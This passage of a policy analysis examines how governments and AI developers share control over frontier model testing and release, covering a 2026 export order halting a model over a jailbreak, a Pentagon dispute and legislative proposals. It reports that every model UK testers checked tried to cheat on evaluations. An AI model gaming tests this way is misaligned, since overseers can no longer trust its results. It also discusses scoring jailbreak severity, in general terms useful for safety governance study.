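Lutnick sent his letter when the June executive order was ten days old and officials still had seven weeks to write its testing framework. The order preserved agencies' existing powers, so he could require a licence without contradicting its text. No clause in a voluntary agreement could have taken those powers away, though one might have affected how he used them.

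A developer's most obvious safeguard is a promise that the government will use test results only to improve the model. That promise would have made no difference in June, because the damaging evidence came from Amazon rather than the joint tests. An agreement that covers only what the two sides learn from each other leaves out much of what may alarm them.

A clause requiring notice and time for repairs looks more useful, although the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to make repairs. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a repair, and what facts they had given the company (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Sacks says officials did ask for a repair, but Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions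 no such request. A written notice would at least have left a record of what either side refused to do.

A shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is would also have helped. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hoping that developers and governments can discuss the risks "in consistent terms". The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it.

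However, the scale gives mixed results for the Amazon technique. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the technique scores low on two counts, because it added almost nothing to what other models could do and worked for a narrow range of tasks. It scores high on the other two, because asking a model to read some code and fix it takes little skill and other people could easily think of it. A company would probably stress the low scores and a worried official the high ones. Unless they had agreed in advance how to weigh the four scores, the scale would have helped them organise their argument but not reach a decision.

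A clause requiring a quick joint retest would probably have been the most useful in this dispute. For example, the agreement could have required CAISI and the developer to test any reported bypass together within 72 hours. In the meantime, the developer would send the affected type of request to a weaker model, as Fable already did when it blocked a request. Commerce could still act at once if it had evidence of an attack under way, but it would have to tell the developer what the evidence was. Three days seems feasible because Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique by the evening of June 12. CAISI and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so Lutnick could have imposed this procedure on his own department without asking Congress.

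Such a clause would have needed to say when a restriction ends as well as when it begins. The four House members asked Lutnick what would persuade him to restore access and who in the administration would decide. Anthropic had nothing in writing on either point, so it could not know whether repairing the classifier would be enough. In the end, Lutnick also obtained promises about models Anthropic had not yet built.

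### Residual control

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the fact that contracts are always incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee every event or describe each one precisely enough for a court. Somebody still has to decide what happens when the contract doesn't cover an event. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make that decision, which they call residual control.

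They use insurance agents as an example. An agent can sell quick policies or work harder to find customers who will renew for years. If the insurance company owns the customer list, it can drop the agent and keep the customers, so the agent has less reason to look for loyal ones. If the agent owns the list, the company has less reason to spend money on customers whom the agent may take to a competitor. Whoever lacks control invests less, because the other party can demand a larger share of the benefit later. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) extended this to groups of people who work with the same assets. An owner can exclude the others from the asset, which gives them a reason to please the owner.

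Anthropic owned Fable, and on June 9 it could decide by itself to release the model. By June 12 it needed Commerce's permission to serve foreigners. Because it could not tell who was foreign, it had effectively lost control over serving Americans too, so Commerce's practical power was broader than its formal power. A developer that could verify nationality could obey a similar order and keep most of its American customers, though it would still lose its foreign staff's help.

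The timing resembles what economists call a hold-up, in which one party waits until the other has spent its money before asking for better terms. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards and launched the product. It then had to negotiate while its customers waited. Nothing shows that officials planned this, and they may simply have feared a cyberattack. But the next developer that considers inviting the government in will look mainly at how the episode ended.

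The risk of a government halt could affect how much access a developer gives for testing. Suppose a developer that gives the government deeper access loses 10 units, for example in staff time and delay, and gains 15 in better safeguards and goodwill, for a net gain of 5. Suppose it would also lose 40 if the government ordered a halt. If access raises the chance of a halt by *d*, the developer's net gain is 5 − 40*d*, which reaches zero when *d* is 0.125. The developer will therefore withhold that access if it thinks access raises the chance of a halt by more than 12.5 percentage points.

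| Chance of a halt without access | Chance of a halt with access | Cost of a halt | Developer's net gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40 | 1 |
| 0% | 20% | 40 | −3 |
| 0% | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| 30% | 20% | 40 | 9 |

In the second row, the developer refuses access. If access would have been worth 20 to the government, both sides lose out because of a shortfall of 3. The third row shows how an agreement could avoid this by halving the cost of a halt, perhaps by keeping the model available to approved customers and the developer's own staff. Access would then be worthwhile for the developer again, without reducing the government's power to act.

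The last row covers the state's ability to act without any access, which the simple calculation omits. A government that knows little about a model may be more likely to halt it, in which case giving it access protects the developer. Kessler encouraged developers to think this way when he told the House committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if the companies did not follow the voluntary route. This reasoning may help explain why Anthropic offered more access after the halt, although it was also bargaining to get its models back.

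Because governments and developers deal with each other repeatedly, developers may share less after a government halts models on weak evidence, and officials may be less patient after a developer ignores a serious warning. This encourages restraint on both sides, though less so among officials who expect to leave their jobs soon. The calculation also treats every halt as a pure loss, but a halt that prevented a disaster could save the developer from lawsuits costing far more than 40. A company about to sell shares to the public may fear a halt more than it would based on average cost alone.

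OpenAI's behaviour that month is consistent with this reasoning. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It did so at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman complained publicly that this was not quite the best process, but complied. The order to Anthropic two weeks earlier may have influenced him, though he might well have agreed anyway.

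### The Pentagon dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before Fable existed and concerned how a customer could use a model. The Pentagon, which had used Claude since 2024, wanted to be free to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides could not agree on new contract terms. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)).

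Joint testing continued anyway. From about late April, when Anthropic was already suing the government, it worked with CAISI, the Treasury, White House offices and national-security agencies, and American officials helped test Fable's safeguards. The export order threatened testing more than the Pentagon's designation did, because it came from CAISI's department and concerned the safeguards the testers had examined.

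Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another because the government relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the company's designation as a supply chain risk under a military procurement law, which defines such a risk in terms of sabotage by an "adversary". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no notice or chance to reply. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), their assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how the technology worked, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled".

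In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). On September 25 it upheld that designation, two to one. The law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The judges accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures before excluding Anthropic, but considered the error harmless (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, but the rest of the government may still use it.

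On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

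Both judgments affect joint testing. Judge Lin noted that officials had kept discussing possible work with Anthropic on Mythos for sensitive purposes, and treated this as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* (2026)). The government's cooperation weakened its case in court. A non-prejudice clause is meant to prevent this, and would have protected the government here to Anthropic's disadvantage. A cautious government lawyer might now advise an agency in a dispute with a developer to stop cooperating altogether, which would harm testing.

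In the appeals court's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into the model (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Every developer with serious safeguards trains in such restrictions. Taken literally, the court's reasoning would let one department exclude a supplier for the kind of training that another department tests and encourages. So far, the Pentagon has used this reasoning only in a dispute over contract terms.

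### When the developer withholds a model or releases it anyway

Developers also have residual control, because the testing agreements apparently do not oblige them to submit a model or wait for the results. The clearest documented case is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026. It is unclear whether this was a commercial decision, a response to American pressure or both. The White House was asking that month for American agencies to test new models first. Anthropic had a stronger incentive than most developers to agree, since Lutnick had kept the power to restore the export controls if the company broke its commitments on future models.

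Losing access to developers' models matters more to a tester than one missed report. UK AISI's hardest simulated network is useful only if developers keep submitting models. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the institute made a large investment that depends on an asset someone else controls. If developers often withheld their models, the institute would have good reason to build cheaper tests that also worked on published models, and the government would learn less about the most capable models.

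There appears to be no public record of an American developer signing a testing agreement and then releasing a major model without submitting it for testing. The lack of a record is weak evidence that this has never happened, because neither CAISI nor the companies publish a list of the models the government tested before release. Meta still had no agreement in June, so it could release an untested model without breaking any promise to CAISI.

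The Fable case may also involve a different kind of failure by the developer. If Sacks is right, Anthropic knew of a dangerous bypass and kept selling the model after officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Bove, citing Politico, also reports that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable down voluntarily, so Sacks is not the only source for the claim that officials asked. Whether Anthropic was wrong to refuse depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the available evidence mostly favours the company. But a developer with a worse model and a weaker case could have refused in the same way, and no published term of the testing agreements would have required it to act.

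At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler pointed to his office's powers over distribution. Those powers are a poor substitute for a duty to submit models, because the government can use them only against a model it already knows about. A more modest clause could require the developer to tell the testers in writing, before each major release, whether it will submit the model and, if not, why. This would place almost no burden on the company, and in September it would have given UK AISI a written reason for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

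## Arguments for leaving control open and for settling it first

On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic published a proposal to give the US government legal authority to block dangerous models. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed making government testing compulsory while leaving every release decision to the developer. Both companies were already voluntarily letting CAISI test their models, and neither seems to have considered that arrangement permanent. Others want public ownership or no gatekeeper.

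### Reasons to start before settling control

The simplest reason to leave control open is speed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". He concluded that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work. He was referring to standards that companies agree among themselves, but his reasoning also applies to government testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on compulsory testing has not moved since September 2025, and in the meantime CAISI has signed agreements with three more developers. The argument depends on voluntary schemes and legislation proceeding side by side, but a voluntary scheme that works tolerably well gives legislators a reason to put off a difficult vote.

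Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also explains why early rules tend to focus on the wrong things. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic met a version of this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is much harder to change than a company's policy.

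Both sides have since learned things from joint testing that a 2024 law would have missed. UK AISI first reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, and a legal threshold written earlier would probably have had no rule for scoring those runs. But Amodei applies the argument only to 2023 and 2024. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, so anyone who uses his reasoning to defend a standstill today has to say what the parties still need to learn.

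Learning also continues after a law passes. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting act in 2022, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Developers may also share more when giving access does not mean giving up authority. OpenAI comes closest to making this argument. It wants compulsory tests that do not discourage companies from releasing improved models in small steps, and it prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". The economics of residual control also suggests this, because a developer that fears losing control of its model has a reason to show less of it.

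There is some evidence that legal duties lead companies to give guarded answers. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and suggests this may be partly because the scope of the European reporting duty is uncertain. Neither case shows that companies reveal more when they are free to choose. Anthropic was free to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and did not, and outsiders can't tell how much a company withholds, whether disclosure is required or voluntary.

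### A legal power to test and to block

OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces and criticises clause by clause, starts from the principle that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

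Khan thinks this amounts to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) with a disclosure requirement. She accepts it could work for most risks, but it is weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo one. She also objects that the deadline would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

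An extension would help with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage of staff. Suppose CAISI can finish two evaluations a month and developers submit three. Under OpenAI's rule, one model in three would be released without a completed test. If extensions were unlimited, twelve models would be waiting after a year, which is six months of work for CAISI. A limit on extensions would only postpone the untested releases. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget. That money would probably improve testing more than either default.

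Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model. He compares these models to aircraft, which must meet the Federal Aviation Administration's safety standards before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party, either a public agency or a government-authorised private body, would first test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could act only on those risks, subject to protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

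The legislative proposals summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

These limits might not have saved Fable, since the government's complaint was about cyberattacks, which are on Amodei's list. But Lutnick would have had to base his decision on an independent assessment, and Anthropic would have known which standard it had supposedly failed.

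By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises his five rules. Developers would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. State agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

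Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days on itself. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay that long is a real disadvantage in this industry, though Anthropic chose the length and could end the delay at any time.

Any power to block a release needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which safety institutes could pause development, but they concede that evaluations cannot give total confidence that a model is safe. They contrast two approaches. Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify stopping a model, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could use it to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply positive evidence of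 safety. An inconclusive test would allow release under Righetti's approach but block it under Miotti and Wasil's. Because many results are uncertain, the burden of proof could decide more releases than the wording of the power to block them.

According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Even a sympathetic reader such as thezvi doubts that compulsory testing would have much force. The major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a requirement only to test would change little.

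### Settling who owns the models

The second rival position is to change who owns the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would build computing clusters and train frontier models together. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of technology and access. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well and eventually absorb the remaining private projects.

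Belfield's main premise is that training will become too expensive for almost any single company. He ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The table groups the properties for which he ranks the projects in the same order.

| Properties | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
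| Avoiding rivalry, conflict and misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than resolve it. The allied project comes first on five of the seven properties, but feasibility should get more than a seventh of the weight, because a project that never starts has none of the other properties. The project has probably become less feasible since he wrote, because in September the White House asked for new models to be held back from British testers, and the allies in this project would share the models themselves.

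Joint ownership also leaves the owners to argue about individual decisions. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This would give each party a veto over training, but it leaves open who may use the finished model and who can withdraw it once one member's hospitals and another member's army depend on it.

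A public stake is a smaller step, and two recent American cases show that owning shares in a company and controlling it can be only loosely connected. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the public has a share of the profits but little say over the company. Two months earlier the government had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Such a veto is much closer to what someone worried about a dangerous release would want, and it requires hardly any stock.

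Buying full control would be extremely expensive. In September, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* put Anthropic's expected stock-market value at more than $2 trillion, so 51% of Anthropic alone would cost over $1 trillion. The government would still have to pay if it seized the shares, because the Constitution requires just compensation for taking private property. A golden share limited to the release and withdrawal of models would cost far less, though a statute could create the same power over every developer at once.

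Nationalisation would remove the bargaining over access, but the government would then be testing its own product and would have its own reasons to use it quickly. Belfield ranks national projects worst for misuse, partly because concentrating so much power could undermine democracy.

Some politicians would prefer that nobody owned the most powerful systems. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Someone would still have to test models to determine which ones the ban covered.

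### The objection to any gatekeeper

The third position is that government gatekeeping is harmful no matter who designs it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from competition, because established companies can afford compliance and newcomers can't. The New Indian Express connects this worry to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and the newspaper answers that, on Stigler's account, they seek regulation that will bankrupt other companies.

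Anthropic's thresholds are meant to exempt small companies, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden. One reason, according to Khan's comments on OpenAI's blueprint, is that audits and evaluations still impose a cost on a startup when it tries to enter the frontier group, and nobody has said who would pay. The cartel argument is therefore reasonable, but it concerns where the threshold lies and who pays, and legislators can change both without giving up the tests.

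Opponents of gatekeeping also fear that China would catch up while American models waited for approval, and Trump has used this to argue for lighter rules. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals decide whether to race or pause. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to close the gap. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is restricted. That supports the worry about a long pause by one side. A 30-day test would delay a developer much less, particularly if the developer runs it alongside its own work.

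How officials behaved in 2026 may be the best evidence against gatekeeping. Lutnick's open-ended controls on Fable and Mythos are an example of the arbitrary power that opponents of a licensing law fear. But he imposed them without one. The lack of a statute on frontier models did not keep the government out of release decisions, and it left Anthropic without the notice, standards and appeal that a decent statute would contain.

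### Three existing regimes

The European Union has gone furthest in settling these questions by law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model, including source code. Article 93 lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer does not comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so these powers matter mainly once a model is on the market.

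Illinois's SB 315 relies on disclosure. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits. Khan objects to a similar audit in OpenAI's blueprint because the developer hires and pays the auditor and there are few qualified auditors. Both objections probably apply in Illinois too. Fines under such laws can also be small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

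The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. Its signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, and in December they agreed on dates for both. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

| Regime | Who may demand access | Who may stop a release | Cost of refusing |
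|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, by requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The developer | A breach of state law |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The developer | Damage to reputation and to relations with the White House |

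An American developer that sells its models in Europe is thus already subject to a regulator that can order a withdrawal there, without having had to give up ownership. The regime in Illinois may not last. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that cover the same risks as a new federal law. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws in a single vote, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to build, leaving neither in force. Settling control first can therefore abolish working rules before their replacements are ready.

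### Whether delay favours the developer

The main objection to a standstill is that delay favors the developer. While the parties leave control open, the developer keeps the weights, trains the next model and signs up customers who would suffer if the government switched the model off. Amodei himself worried in June that the government's first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

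Defenders of a standstill reply that the government gives up nothing by waiting. After nearly two years of joint testing, the Commerce Department could still make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. Belfield adds that governments could make the supply of advanced chips depend on a developer's cooperation. That condition would be harder to ignore than a testing agreement, because developers need the chips to train frontier models.

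But a government may keep the formal power to halt a model after a halt has become too damaging to use. Suppose officials expect that a halt today would prevent harm of 15 and impose losses of 10 on everyone who relies on the model, so a halt is worthwhile. If the harm doubles every year and the losses double every six months, the two are equal after about seven months. After a year, a halt would prevent harm of only 30 and impose losses of 40. If the growth rates are reversed, a halt after a year would prevent harm of 60 and impose losses of 20, and the delay would have strengthened the government's position.

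The Fable case is weak evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. Fable had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick's letter arrived, so few customers could have depended on it yet. Halting a model that banks and federal agencies had used for a year would be a much harder test. The government could gather evidence without waiting for a crisis by asking its own agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure every six months how long they would need to switch to another supplier. If the switching time kept rising, the objection would be stronger.

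The texts of the testing agreements would also help show whether delay favours developers. If successive versions gave testers deeper access and more time, it would not be favouring them, at least in Washington. Anthropic's promises after the Fable order suggest movement in that direction. Britain has no power comparable to the one the US government used in June, so the objection that delay favours developers already looks stronger there. A court ruling on whether remote use of a model counts as an export would also matter, because the US government would no longer have that power if it lost.

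CAISI could publish how many of its evaluations led a developer to change or postpone a release without being threatened. A high number would suggest that cooperation works while control and ownership stay unsettled. If developers acted only after threats, the government would already be relying on its coercive powers, and Congress would have a better case for specifying in law when officials may use them.

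Evidence is hardest to get about models that a developer uses only internally. Export controls and recalls mainly affect distribution, and a developer can gain a great deal from an unreleased model that helps to build the next one. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could measure how many weeks pass between a model's first internal use and the government's first access to it. If that gap kept growing, the government would keep its powers over products but gradually lose them over the developers' most capable models.
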